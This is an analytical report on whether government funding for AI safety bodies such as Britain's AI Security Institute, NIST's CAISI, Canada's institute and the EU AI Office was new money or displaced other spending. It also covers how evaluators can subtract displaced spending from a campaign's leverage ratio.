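Obernolte, the sponsor, called that sum "insufficient" for the duties the bill would give CAISI, Roll Call reported. The committee then added more duties by voice vote, including evaluating AI that carries out AI research and developing standards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a larger sum but didn't want to put the bill at risk. Obernolte withdrew the $100 million amendment and another that would have lifted a limit on how many technical experts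 CAISI could hire. He said it wasn't yet possible to know how much money CAISI needs.

The $100 million would be ten times the current ceiling, so who pays would matter much more. It is as much as the administration requested for quantum science and biotechnology combined. If Congress appropriated the full amount but kept the laboratories at the requested $729.2 million, NIST would have to find $73 million beyond the CAISI increase already in the request. If NIST spread the cut evenly, everything else in the laboratories, including its other AI research, would lose another 10 per cent.

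## Was the money for Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts new?

Britain spent hardly any public money on testing advanced AI before 2023, so nearly all of AISI's budget has probably added to spending on AI safety. It is much less clear that AISI has added to public research spending. The government's three main announcements were £100 million in April 2023, £240 million in 2025 and £120 million in October 2026.

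### The taskforce of 2023

Rishi Sunak's government announced the £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes the sum as "initial start-up funding" on top of about £900 million for computing. The two sums were therefore separate, but that doesn't show whether the Treasury increased the total budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which became the institute's parent.

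DSIT might have taken the money from its other programmes, or used money that it wasn't going to spend. *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), by CaSE, a group that campaigns for British science, notes that unspent research money has gone back to the Treasury in previous years. If the £100 million came from an underspend, other research lost nothing and the Treasury got less back.

The timing slightly suggests that the money came from DSIT's own budget. The Chancellor had presented a Budget only weeks earlier, and the Treasury usually announces additions to a department's total in a Budget. But it can also add money mid-year. Comparing DSIT's totals before and after doesn't help, because the department had existed only since that February.

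A better test of whether the money was new is the memorandum that a department sends Parliament when it asks to change its budget during the year. In its memorandum for 2025/26, DSIT listed the money the Treasury had added since the last settlement. The list had £156.2 million for the satellite company Eutelsat and £50.2 million for depreciation, but nothing for AISI. AISI's budget that year therefore seems to have come out of the sum already agreed. The equivalent list for 2023/24 could show whether the taskforce's money was new.

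The £100 million also wasn't originally earmarked for safety. The government planned to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on public service procurement, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The taskforce was meant to make Britain a leader in using the technology as well as in making it safe. By November 2023 the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. If the institute spent money meant for the pilots, safety work displaced AI adoption, even if the whole £100 million was new public money. A campaign that helped turn the taskforce towards safety could claim some credit for the safety work that followed, but not for £100 million of new public spending.

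On balance, most of this money was new to AI safety. Whether it was new to DSIT remains open.

### A flat budget, announced twice

In June 2025 the government set research budgets for the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT would get £2 billion to carry out the government's AI plan, including £240 million for AISI. In October DSIT (2025) published its research plans, which gave AISI the same £240 million as £60 million a year for four years.

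The plan cut AISI's budget by 9 per cent in the first year, from £66 million in 2025/26, and then froze it. The table shows DSIT's planned research budgets in millions of pounds.

| Organisation or programme | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Change, 2025/26 to 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,986 | Not comparable |
| EU research programmes | 2,736 | 2,121 | 2,200 | −20% |
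| UK Space Agency | 668 | 679 | 720 | +8% |
| Met Office | 310 | 327 | 347 | +12% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 184 | 220 | 400 | +117% |
| National academies | 217 | 219 | 235 | +8% |
| Office for Life Sciences | 129 | 264 | 146 | +13% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 145 | +12% |
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | −9% |

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of British research. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) warns against comparing UKRI's 2025/26 budget figure with later ones, because only the later figures include some programmes that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had managed itself.

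AISI and the EU programmes are the only budget lines that end the period lower than they started. DSIT attributes the fall in the EU line mainly to the end of a temporary scheme and an automatic correction to Britain's contribution. It noted that AISI's money was "to maintain current operations".

If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, AISI would need about £71 million in 2029/30 to buy what £66 million bought in 2025/26. The planned £60 million a year would therefore be a real-terms cut of 16 per cent by 2029/30. Over the four years to 2029/30, AISI would need about £277 million, £37 million more than it got. Pay for people who can test advanced models may well rise faster than 2 per cent, which would make the cut deeper.

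Whether the £240 million was new depends on what would have happened without it. If AISI would otherwise have kept receiving £66 million a year, it lost £24 million before inflation. If the government would have closed the institute when the old budget ran out, all £240 million was new. The first case seems more realistic to me, since ministers had renamed the institute only a few months earlier and showed no sign of wanting to close it.

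The plan didn't expand AISI, so it could hardly have displaced other research that way. The strongest case for displacement is that DSIT could have spent the £60 million a year on something else. Giving all of it to UKRI would have made UKRI's budget about 0.6 per cent larger. DSIT's research total, £58.5 billion over the four years, was due to grow faster than prices, and DSIT hadn't yet published how it would divide £3.1 billion of that, which was 13 times AISI's whole allocation.

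AISI probably competed for money most directly with other AI programmes. The £2 billion AI plan also had to cover a twentyfold expansion of the computing capacity available to British AI researchers and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. AISI took money from those programmes only if ministers fixed the £2 billion before dividing it up, and we can't tell from the published total whether they did.

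None of these sums was a legal minimum or maximum. DSIT asked readers to treat its figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money from programmes that underspend or underperform. DSIT again warned in a 2026/27 budget memorandum that ministers might redeploy underspends during the year. AISI could therefore have ended up with more or less than £60 million, and confirming the amount would require its actual spending figures.

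### The break-up of the science department

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and the minister confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion for the year. The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September, which is consistent with AISI's move.

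AISI no longer shares a departmental spending limit with the research councils, so an increase in its budget would now first put at risk other programmes funded by the Prime Minister's office. The Treasury could still cut research to pay for AISI, but only by moving money between departments.

The reorganisation also makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. BIST has £62 billion for capital spending over the four years, compared with £58.5 billion in DSIT's research plan. The £3.5 billion difference doesn't measure growth in research, because BIST's figure includes investment by the old business department, and AISI's £240 million should have left the science budget when the institute moved. A comparison that ignores these changes could report AISI's transfer as a cut to research, or the business department's money as an increase.

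An evaluator would do better to track individual budget lines, such as UKRI's, before and after the change. Even this will take time, because the government was still negotiating some of the new departments' budgets in late October.

### The £120 million of October 2026

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the latest increase on 24 October, four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say what period this covers, but it described £10 million for studying AI's effects on jobs as an annual sum, so the £120 million is probably a total for several years.

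The number of years matters a great deal. The table, which is in millions of pounds, assumes that the £120 million comes on top of the £60 million a year already planned.

| Years the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's budget in those years | AISI's budget in 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
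| 2027/28 only | 120 | 180 | 60 |

The longer periods would leave AISI's funding well above the £71 million it needs in 2029/30 to keep up with inflation, while the shorter ones would raise its funding temporarily and then return it to £60 million.

If all £120 million arrives by March 2030, about £37 million of it would make up for the cut and inflation since 2025/26, and the other £83 million would pay for a larger institute. The whole £120 million is new compared with the October 2025 plan, but about 70 per cent is new if AISI would otherwise have kept its 2025/26 purchasing power.

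Adding up the announcements would be a worse mistake. The government announced £240 million for AISI in June 2025 and again that October, then announced the £120 million before the Budget and again in it. The four announcements total £720 million, twice the £360 million it has promised for the period from April 2026.

The wider package is also a limited guide to AI safety spending. Two days before the Budget, Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put it at more than £600 million. On Budget day Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put it at more than £700 million, much of it already announced. The package includes £130 million for two cyber defence programmes and an additional £60 million to invest in British AI companies. Apart from AISI, the item closest to AI safety is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond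 to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. AISI and the unit together account for £160 million, less than a quarter of the Budget-day total.

The new unit may also compete with AISI for the same few specialists. Anyone it hires from AISI would add to safety work only if AISI found a replacement. The government could reduce this risk by having the unit use AISI's tests instead of building its own.

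### Did other research pay for it?

The research total did not rise with AISI's budget. British accounts treat research as capital spending, which is meant to produce growth later, and the October Budget cut every department's capital budget by 1 per cent from 2027/28 to 2029/30. The government had already announced a 1 per cent cut over four years in June. Coe (2026) estimates in *The Budget* that BIST will have about £1 billion less as a result. UKRI takes the largest share of BIST's capital budget, so its grants will probably be cut too.

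The government made the cuts to raise money for defence, and AISI's £120 million is only about an eighth of BIST's loss, so the two facts together don't establish that research paid for AISI. A plan for more defence spending, published in June, left £4.7 billion of savings to be found in the autumn. The Budget took them from capital budgets, including £3 billion from the new 1 per cent cut. BIST's secretary of state, Jonathan Reynolds, had already told MPs that part of the defence money had to come from the old science department's budget.

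The size of the defence gap was known four months before Healey announced AISI's increase, and a uniform 1 per cent cut looks like a way to close a large gap rather than to find £120 million. The cut would probably have been the same without AISI. If so, the increase did not displace any research through the cut.

HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that all the Budget's policies are "fully funded over the forecast". That covers tax changes, savings and everything else together, and doesn't link the £120 million increase for AISI to any particular saving. The government also expects to meet its borrowing rule in 2029/30 with £15 billion to spare, more than 100 times that increase, so it had room to fund it without matching cuts. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because public finances are tight in other respects and the same spare money could be used to justify every new programme.

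Earlier research cuts are no better as evidence of displacement. Banks (2026), in *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, reported in July that cuts at UKRI had led to the cancellation of several significant international projects. The report came three months before AISI got its increase, in a year when AISI's budget had fallen. Blaming AISI for those cancellations would mean arguing that the government should have spent AISI's existing £60 million on physics, which is a separate question from whether the increase displaced other research.

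The same Budget contains a much clearer example of existing money being given a new name. UKRI will "concentrate" £1 billion on "big bets" in regional clusters of industry. Coe's working assumption is that UKRI will rebadge its existing industrial programmes and innovation grants to fit. The government's wording supports this, since it described channelling funding rather than adding any, whereas it called AISI's £120 million "additional".

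AISI's increase is therefore very likely a net addition to safety spending, and probably did little measurable harm to other research. This conclusion is weaker because budget figures are missing for some years and the source of the increase is unknown. A year-by-year budget for AISI, alongside the totals for its new parent, would show whether the Treasury raised the parent's spending limit or told it to fund the increase from its existing budget.

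### The biosecurity laboratory and the companies' credits

The largest item in the October package is £165 million for biosecurity. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will also be partners.

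The £100 million of public money has nominally attracted £200 million of private money, but the credits are not cash and the companies are not doing £200 million of research. This two-to-one ratio therefore supports neither DSIT's claim that each pound of public research spending brings in an average of £2 of private research over the long run, nor the Congressional Budget Office's much lower US figure of 25 cents per dollar.

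The credits are worth different amounts to the companies and the laboratory. Suppose the laboratory uses £50 million of them at list price, and running the models costs the companies a fifth of that, or £10 million. If the laboratory would otherwise have spent £5 million of its own budget on model access, the credits free that £5 million for staff and equipment. One could therefore describe the same gift as £200 million, £50 million, £10 million or £5 million, but the laboratory can redirect only the £5 million.

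The companies may also be giving the laboratory access that they would otherwise have given to university biologists. Like directly provided foreign aid, the credits won't appear in the government's spending accounts, so an evaluator would have to ask the companies or the laboratory how many credits the laboratory used.

It is debatable whether any of this counts as AI safety. A laboratory that uses AI to spot a new pathogen protects people from biological threats, including ones that AI might make easier to create, but it doesn't test or control AI models. I would leave it out of an AI safety total. Anyone who included it would also need to look for cuts to the government's existing disease surveillance, where relabelling would be easiest.

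### Canada and the European Union

Canada's spring 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing. The government launched the institute that November. The money was probably new, since ministers created a separate sum for a body that didn't yet exist, and C$10 million a year is too little to have much effect on other federal research.

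The main doubt is whether some of the Canadian institute's budget went to existing projects under new names. The institute runs its research through the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, and CIFAR, a charity that already managed much of Canada's public funding for AI research. Both had AI projects before 2024 that they could have counted towards the new budget. Comparing their project lists from before and after the launch would show how many projects had only changed names.

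The European AI Office looks much more like a reorganisation. The European Commission created it in early 2024 inside its digital department and built it around an existing AI directorate, so many of its first staff had already been working on AI for the Commission. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, but the office's duties go well beyond safety and include promoting innovation and robotics. Only one of its original five units had "safety" in its name. Counting all 140 as new safety staff would overstate both how many were new and how many worked on safety.

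The EU AI Office's money probably also came largely from existing programmes. The office opened in 2024 under EU spending ceilings fixed for 2021 to 2027, so the Commission had little room to increase its total spending. Spending on the technical specialists the office has since recruited to supervise the most advanced models is more likely to be new. Measuring the increase would require the staff lists of the Commission's digital department from before and after 2024, including whether anyone took over the work of the officials who transferred to the office.

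## How should a leverage estimate subtract displaced spending?

A campaign's leverage ratio is the public money it moved divided by the campaign's cost. The ratio is the same whether the new appropriation pays for new safety work or for a team the agency already had. To correct for this, an evaluator has to estimate how much money the campaign moved and subtract the value of what that money replaced.

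### How much money did the campaign move?

The expected money moved is

M = A × Δp × T

where A is the extra money at stake each year, Δp is how much the campaign raised the chance of getting it, and T is the number of years the difference lasts.

A hypothetical campaign costs $2 million and raises the chance of an extra $16 million a year for three years from 30 to 40 per cent. The expected money moved is $4.8 million, or 2.4 times the campaign's cost. The campaign itself moves either $48 million or nothing, and $4.8 million is the average a donor could expect from many campaigns like it.

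All three terms are easy to overstate. A should count only the money that depends on the campaign winning, not the whole appropriation. If the legislature would have given $6 million a year even to a losing campaign, only $10 million was at stake and the ratio is 1.5. Winning an authorisation does not by itself move any money. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $26.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, NIST and the Energy Department's science office for fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated over $7 billion less (Pethokoukis, 2025, *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*). The agencies would have received most of the authorised total anyway, so the shortfall was a much larger share of the promised increase than of the total.

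T ends when a later legislature cuts the money, or when the budget would have reached the same level without the campaign. If there is a one-in-three chance each year that the difference disappears, it lasts three years on average. If the chance is one in ten, it lasts ten years on average and the ratio rises from 2.4 to 8. Few people could say which chance is right for a new institute. Coefficient Giving, a large US philanthropic funder, has to make its own judgments about, among other things, the success rate of policy grants and how long a programme's effects last.

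Leverage estimates can also double-count money when groups campaign together. Suppose the appropriation needed two campaigns, each costing $2 million, and neither would have made any difference alone. Each can truthfully claim to have moved $4.8 million, but together they spent $4 million to move that $4.8 million, a ratio of 1.2. Donors who add up the claims of every group that signed a letter to Congress will count the same money many times.

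### Subtracting what the money replaced

Δp already allows for the chance that the legislature would have acted anyway, so the next step should deal only with what the appropriation displaced once it passed. Each dollar came from somewhere. Let s be the share of the money that came from a particular source, and v the value of a dollar spent there relative to a dollar of the new safety spending. Then

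net ratio = (M / C) × (1 − the sum over all sources of s × v)

where C is the cost of the campaign. The table applies this to the invented campaign under two assumptions about where the $16 million came from. The "close substitutes" could be an agency's older work on testing AI systems for reliability.

| Source of the money | Value of a dollar there | Share, mixed sources | Loss | Share, mostly substitutes | Loss |
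|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes for the new safety work | 0.8 | 30% | 0.24 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Other research | 0.1 | 30% | 0.03 | 0% | 0 |
| Taxes or borrowing | 0 | 40% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Total loss per dollar | | | 0.27 | | 0.64 |
| Net ratio | | | 1.75 | | 0.86 |

When the money comes from mixed sources, 60 per cent of it displaces other spending, but the ratio falls by only 27 per cent because half of the displaced work was worth little to this evaluator. Deducting the full 60 per cent would have cut the ratio to 0.96. When the money comes mostly from close substitutes, the campaign moves less than a dollar of useful safety spending for each dollar it costs.

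A net ratio of 0.86 means the donors should have paid for safety research directly, provided a government dollar achieves as much as a donor's dollar. At a ratio of 1.75, the campaign is the better choice as long as a government dollar is worth at least 57 cents of a donor's money. At 0.86, a government dollar would have to be worth about $1.16, which is possible if a public institute can test unreleased models that no charity could access.

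Higher pay needs a separate deduction. Suppose a fifth of the new money goes on raises for people who would have done the same safety work anyway. The $4.8 million then buys only $3.84 million of extra work, while the $1.3 million loss from displacement stays the same, because the other programmes lost that money however the institute spent it. The net ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.27. An economist measuring gains to society as a whole would count the raises as a transfer from taxpayers to researchers, not as a pure loss.

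### When other funders react

The calculation so far covers where the public money came from. A foundation or company may also change its own spending in response to public funding, and a funder that withdraws can still spend its money elsewhere.

GiveWell (2024), a US charity evaluator, uses a wedding registry to illustrate how one funder's spending affects another's. If a friend has already bought the toaster, you buy something else, which GiveWell calls "funging" or fungibility. If the couple have asked for 12 place settings of cutlery and other guests have bought only six, you might buy the rest, which GiveWell calls "leverage". GiveWell's "leverage" therefore means crowding in, which is narrower than a leverage ratio.

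GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) sets out the arithmetic with a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 on pills, leading the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. In 2011 GiveWell would have counted all $10,000 as a cost, or $10 per life. From 2014 to 2016 it would have discounted the government's share by half, giving $7.50. It now counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and subtracts the 250 lives from the benefits, which gives about $6.67.

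The same rule applies to displacement. The estimate should subtract the value of what the other funder stopped doing and add the value of what it did instead. Suppose each new government dollar leads a foundation to withdraw 20 cents from safety work as good as the government's. If the foundation moves those 20 cents to another safety project 90 per cent as good, the loss is 2 cents, and the net ratio in the mixed-source example falls from 1.75 to 1.70. If it moves them to a cause outside safety that the evaluator values a tenth as much, the loss is 18 cents and the ratio falls to 1.32.

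Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, uses a model close to the milder case. It treats a community of donors as one agent that spends a shared budget on the most cost-effective projects first. When an outsider pays for one of those projects, the community moves its money to the best project still unfunded. The loss is the difference in cost-effectiveness between the two projects, which is small if there are plenty of good ones. The model seems too optimistic for a field with few large funders and a shortage of qualified people, where the next-best project may be much worse. It also wouldn't apply to a foundation that set a fixed budget for AI safety and then cut it because the government had started funding the field.

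An estimate that subtracts displaced spending should also add the value of any extra spending that the budget attracts, known as crowding in. Suppose each public dollar leads companies to spend 10 cents more on safety tests worth 0.8 per dollar, and that money would otherwise have gone to research worth 0.1 per dollar. The gain is 7 cents, and the net ratio rises from 1.75 to 1.92. But the displaced research would have attracted other money too. The Congressional Budget Office assumes 25 cents for each federal non-defence research dollar. If a safety institute attracts less than a biology laboratory does, an evaluator who adds the institute's 10 cents without deducting the laboratory's 25 will raise the ratio when it should fall, unless the value given to biology already includes the money it attracts.

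GiveWell's adjustments for what other funders would do can lower or raise a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness. It estimated a 70 per cent chance that a marginal programme of seasonal malaria drugs would go unfunded without the Malaria Consortium, but only a 40 per cent chance that a marginal bednet distribution would go unfunded without the Against Malaria Foundation. The adjustments lowered the bednet charity's estimated cost-effectiveness by only 20 per cent, because the funders who would probably have stepped in would spend their money on other programmes that also do some good. The adjustments doubled the estimate for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms. Governments and drug companies paid about 60 per cent of its costs, and GiveWell expected that most of those resources would otherwise have gone to less valuable uses.

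These results depend on guesses about what governments would have done with the money. GiveWell valued that spending at about 75 per cent of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and called the figure very rough. Its model now has a separate sheet for estimating the value of what other funders would otherwise have spent their money on. Using one shared estimate at least stops an analyst from choosing a convenient figure for a favourite charity. GiveWell also leaves out of the calculation the possibility that governments later adopt a new programme that a charity has demonstrated, and considers it separately. For AI safety that could be a large omission, since a campaign for one country's institute might lead other countries to found their own.

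The ratios that advisory charities publish usually give little information about displaced spending. In 2025 Founders Pledge reported moving $31.10 to charities for every $1 it received, of which it directed $16.90 to projects it rates as high-impact. Both figures cover private giving, so they aren't comparable with public money moved by a campaign. Neither comes with an estimate of what its members would have given without it. If they would have given half as much to the same projects anyway, $16.90 becomes $8.45. The two figures do allow a rough form of value weighting, because the larger counts every donated dollar and the smaller counts only the dollars Founders Pledge thinks are well spent.

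Ratios from different organisations also differ because of their methods. In 2022 Coefficient Giving estimated that its framework made the same grants look 18 per cent more cost-effective than GiveWell's did, a small gap compared with the one between net ratios of 1.75 and 0.86.

### The British government's method

British officials have had a standard formula for this problem for decades, developed for housing and urban regeneration. English Partnerships' *Additionality Guide* (2008), by a former government regeneration agency, calculates the net effect of a project as

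G(1 − L)(1 − D)(1 − S)m − G\*(1 − L\*)(1 − D\*)(1 − S\*)m\*

G is the gross effect, such as the number of jobs created. The other letters stand for adjustments, and each has a counterpart in a safety budget:

- Leakage, L, is the share of the benefits that goes to people outside the target group. A safety institute leaks when its money pays for general AI adoption.
- Displacement, D, is the share matched by losses elsewhere in the target area, such as sales that a subsidised shop takes from its neighbours.
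- Substitution, S, happens inside one organisation. An employer might sack a worker and hire a subsidised one, much as an agency might relabel an old testing team.
- The multiplier, m, adds the further activity that the project sets off, such as spending by its suppliers.

The starred half of the formula repeats the calculation for what would have happened without the project, which officials call deadweight. In one worked example, a business support scheme creates 500 jobs, 80 of which would have existed anyway. With 10 per cent leakage, 50 per cent displacement and a multiplier of 1.15, the scheme adds 218 jobs, less than half of the original 500.

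For campaigns, it is useful to subtract displaced spending from the no-project case as well. Suppose a campaign wins $16 million a year, 40 per cent of which displaces equally good safety work. Without the campaign, the government would have provided $6 million, of which only 10 per cent would have displaced such work, because a small sum can come from unspent funds. The campaign adds $9.6 million minus $5.4 million, or $4.2 million a year. Applying the 40 per cent rate to the extra $10 million would give $6 million instead.

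How much spending counts as displaced depends heavily on where the evaluator draws the boundary. The table shows displacement rates from an evaluation of City Challenge, a British urban regeneration programme.

| Type of project | Within the project area | Within the district | Within the region | Within the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 17% | 38% | 89% | 91% |
| Housing | 10% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
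| Training and education | 8% | 31% | 78% | 80% |
| Business support | 8% | 31% | 75% | 75% |

Local sponsors and a Treasury official could assess the same projects and disagree, with the sponsors reporting that hardly anything was lost and the official that hardly anything was gained, because they draw the boundary in different places. The earlier disagreement between a safety campaigner and a materials scientist over the same $10 million is also about where to draw it.

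The formula values every displaced job the same as a new one. That may suit jobs, but it doesn't suit research budgets, where the dispute is over whether a lost quantum physics grant matters as much as a new safety test. The weights v in the netting formula are meant to account for such differences in value. English Partnerships also cautions that multiplying the adjustments together assumes each one applies equally to all of the project's effects.

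The government has since withdrawn a later version, the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide*, as out of date. The 2026 guidance from MHCLG, the housing ministry, uses a shorter formula, (1 − deadweight) × (1 − displacement). In its example of a riverside site with 60 homes, the ministry takes deadweight to be 20 per cent, since developers would eventually have built on part of the site. It calculates displacement by starting at 100 per cent, subtracting the third of the homes that are social or affordable housing, and scaling down the rest for local prices, recent building and the size of the scheme. That leaves displacement of 11 per cent, so 71 per cent of the homes are additional.

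MHCLG's consultants built this calculator from data on many housing projects, and evaluators of research budgets have no equivalent. The short formula is still a useful check on a campaign's claims, as long as the evaluator replaces deadweight with Δp.

### What is a lost research dollar worth?

The example's weight of 0.1 for other research is a judgement that a dollar of safety research is worth ten dollars of ordinary research, and a conventional economist would ask what that judgement is based on.

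DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) puts the net benefit of civil public research at £8 for every £1, counted over 60 years. It uses evidence that £100 million of public research raises private-sector productivity by £40 million a year after six years, and assumes that this gain shrinks by 5 per cent a year as ideas become outdated. With the government's usual discount rate, a rough calculation from those figures gives about £4 of direct benefit per pound. Most of the rest depends on DSIT's assumption that each public pound draws in £2 of private research, so £8 is too high for displaced work that attracts little private money.

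DSIT also restricts the figure to large, varied portfolios that represent British civil research as a whole, and tells officials not to use it for single programmes. Part of the reason is that a few projects produce most of the gains, so cutting a typical grant may lose very little while cutting one of those few may lose a great deal. DSIT nonetheless quoted the £8 at the top of the budget plan that froze AISI's funding, where a reader could easily take it for the return on any line in the table.

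Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, put the return on US non-defence public research at 140 to 210 per cent a year, compared with 150 to 300 per cent in an earlier draft. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the stock of non-defence research capital raises productivity by about 0.06 per cent. That stock averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so an extra dollar of it raises yearly output by roughly 0.06 / 0.039, or $1.54. They compare their results with two other estimates, 67 per cent for all US research and 55 per cent for private research. They found no clear productivity gain from defence research within 15 years. On this evidence, the loss from displaced spending depends heavily on whether a safety earmark takes money from a health laboratory or a weapons programme.

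None of these studies measures the value of safety research. An economist with no reason to think safety research better or worse than average would give other research a weight of 1, so moving a dollar from quantum physics to AI safety would count as no net gain.

Money from taxes or borrowing also has a cost. A dollar left with a taxpayer is worth a dollar, and taxes do economic damage. If the damage is 20 cents per dollar and ordinary research is worth $8 per dollar, the weight on tax money is $1.20 / $8, or 0.15, for someone who values safety research like any other. *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, tells officials to leave this cost out in most cases because ministers have already fixed departmental budgets. That makes sense for an increase within a fixed total, where the cost is the displaced programme and adding the cost of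 taxation would count it twice. It makes less sense for a campaign that raises the total.

The table recalculates the net ratio for three views of what safety research is worth. It keeps close substitutes at 0.8 throughout.

| Value of safety research compared with ordinary research | Weight on other research | Weight on taxes or borrowing | Net ratio, mixed sources | Net ratio, mostly substitutes |
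|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 0.1 | 0.015 | 1.74 | 0.86 |
| The same | 1 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Half as high | 2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

All three evaluators agree that the campaign was poor value for money if the funds came mostly from close substitutes, but with mixed sources the verdict depends almost entirely on the evaluator's view of safety research. So a donor and an economist who disagree about AI risk can still agree on whether relabelling is a problem, and evidence on it is worth collecting whatever one thinks about AI.

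If ordinary research returns $8 per dollar, safety research that is ten times as valuable would have to return $80 per dollar, or about $1.3 billion for each year's $16 million. If an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the programme would need to reduce its probability by about 1 in 7,800 each year. Whether a funder finds that plausible depends on how likely they think such a catastrophe is and whether they think testing would help to prevent it. Studies of research returns can't settle either question.

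Conventional appraisal doesn't rule out the funder's view. The Green Book tells officials to consider rare, extreme outcomes such as pandemics, and says they generally can't put a money value on national security. DSIT lists AISI's work on securing AI systems among the benefits it could not include in the £8. The two sides also differ on timing. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that the gains from research become clear only after 8 to 15 years, and DSIT counts them for 60. A funder who expects the greatest danger within a decade will give little weight to gains that arrive later, while an economist will discount them by a few per cent a year. But some ordinary research also reduces catastrophic risk, so if a safety earmark displaces work on vaccines or computer security, even the funder should give that work a weight well above 0.1.

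### When nobody knows the displacement rate

Critics could object that these weights and shares are guesses, and that the resulting 1.75 looks more precise than it is and is therefore worse than the unadjusted 2.4. GiveWell took a similar position in 2011, when it declined to adjust for other funders' reactions because it understood them poorly and thought a simple method was harder to manipulate. It now makes such adjustments, but says they involve more guesswork than most of its analysis.

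GiveWell's simple method was cautious because it counted everyone's costs against each charity. Leaving displacement out of a campaign's leverage ratio instead favours the campaign, because it means assuming a displacement rate of zero. That rate is also a guess, and a bad one for an agency that already did some of the work.

MHCLG accepts that additionality is often extremely hard to estimate before a project starts. It tells officials to test a range of figures and to look for the switching value, meaning the rate at which the project stops being worthwhile. For a campaign with a gross ratio of R, the loss per dollar at which the net ratio falls to 1 is

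1 − 1/R

| Gross ratio | Loss per dollar at which the net ratio falls to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33 cents |
| 2.4 | 58 cents |
| 5 | 80 cents |
| 20 | 95 cents |

The invented campaign can therefore lose up to 58 cents per dollar before its net ratio falls below 1. If all of the loss comes from close substitutes weighted at 0.8, it reaches that limit when they supply 73 per cent of the money. An evaluator then only needs to judge whether displacement is likely to exceed 73 per cent. It probably won't if state lotteries are any guide, since 60 to 80 cents of each dollar they reserved for schools reached them. A campaign with a gross ratio above 5 would keep a net ratio above 1 even if all its money came from close substitutes. If all the invented campaign's money comes from research weighted at 0.1, its net ratio is 2.16, so no displacement rate makes it a bad choice for someone who accepts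 that weight.

The campaign's effect on the chance of success may be a larger uncertainty than displacement. The invented campaign's ratio falls from 2.4 with no displacement to 0.86 if 80 per cent of the money comes from close substitutes, a factor of less than three. If the campaign might have raised the chance of success by anything from 2 to 20 percentage points, the gross ratio runs from 0.48 to 4.8, a factor of ten. To break even, the campaign must have raised the chance by 5.7 points if the money came from mixed sources, or 11.6 points if it came mostly from close substitutes. Under the Green Book, officials should correct for over-optimism by scaling down expected benefits by the average error in past forecasts. The same correction would work for campaigners, who tend to overestimate their own influence.

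An evaluator can also go wrong by multiplying the average effect on the chance of success by the average share left after displacement, because the two may be linked. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* advises donors to multiply unrelated uncertainties and consider related ones jointly. Suppose officials were equally likely to have been indifferent to AI safety or already keen on it. If they were indifferent, the campaign raised the chance of success by 18 points and the loss from displacement was 10 per cent, since there was little existing work to cut. If they were keen, it raised the chance by 2 points and the loss was 70 per cent. Using the averages, 10 points and a 40 per cent loss, gives a net ratio of 1.44. Calculating the ratio for each case and then averaging gives 2.02, because most of the money moved comes from the case with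 little displacement.

A campaign might instead make the most difference in a tight year, when the extra money has to come from closely related programmes. Multiplying averages would then overstate the result.

An evaluator can narrow the range with evidence about the particular agency. English Partnerships ranks a study of the project itself above figures borrowed from earlier evaluations, and rejects unjustified default rates. Even in a well-studied field like business support, estimates of the share of jobs displaced in north-east England ranged from 19 per cent for help with finance to 49 per cent for general advice. In the most useful study of a safety budget, the evaluator would compare the agency's spending on related work before and after the appropriation, ask its managers what they had planned to spend without it, and check their answers against draft budgets.
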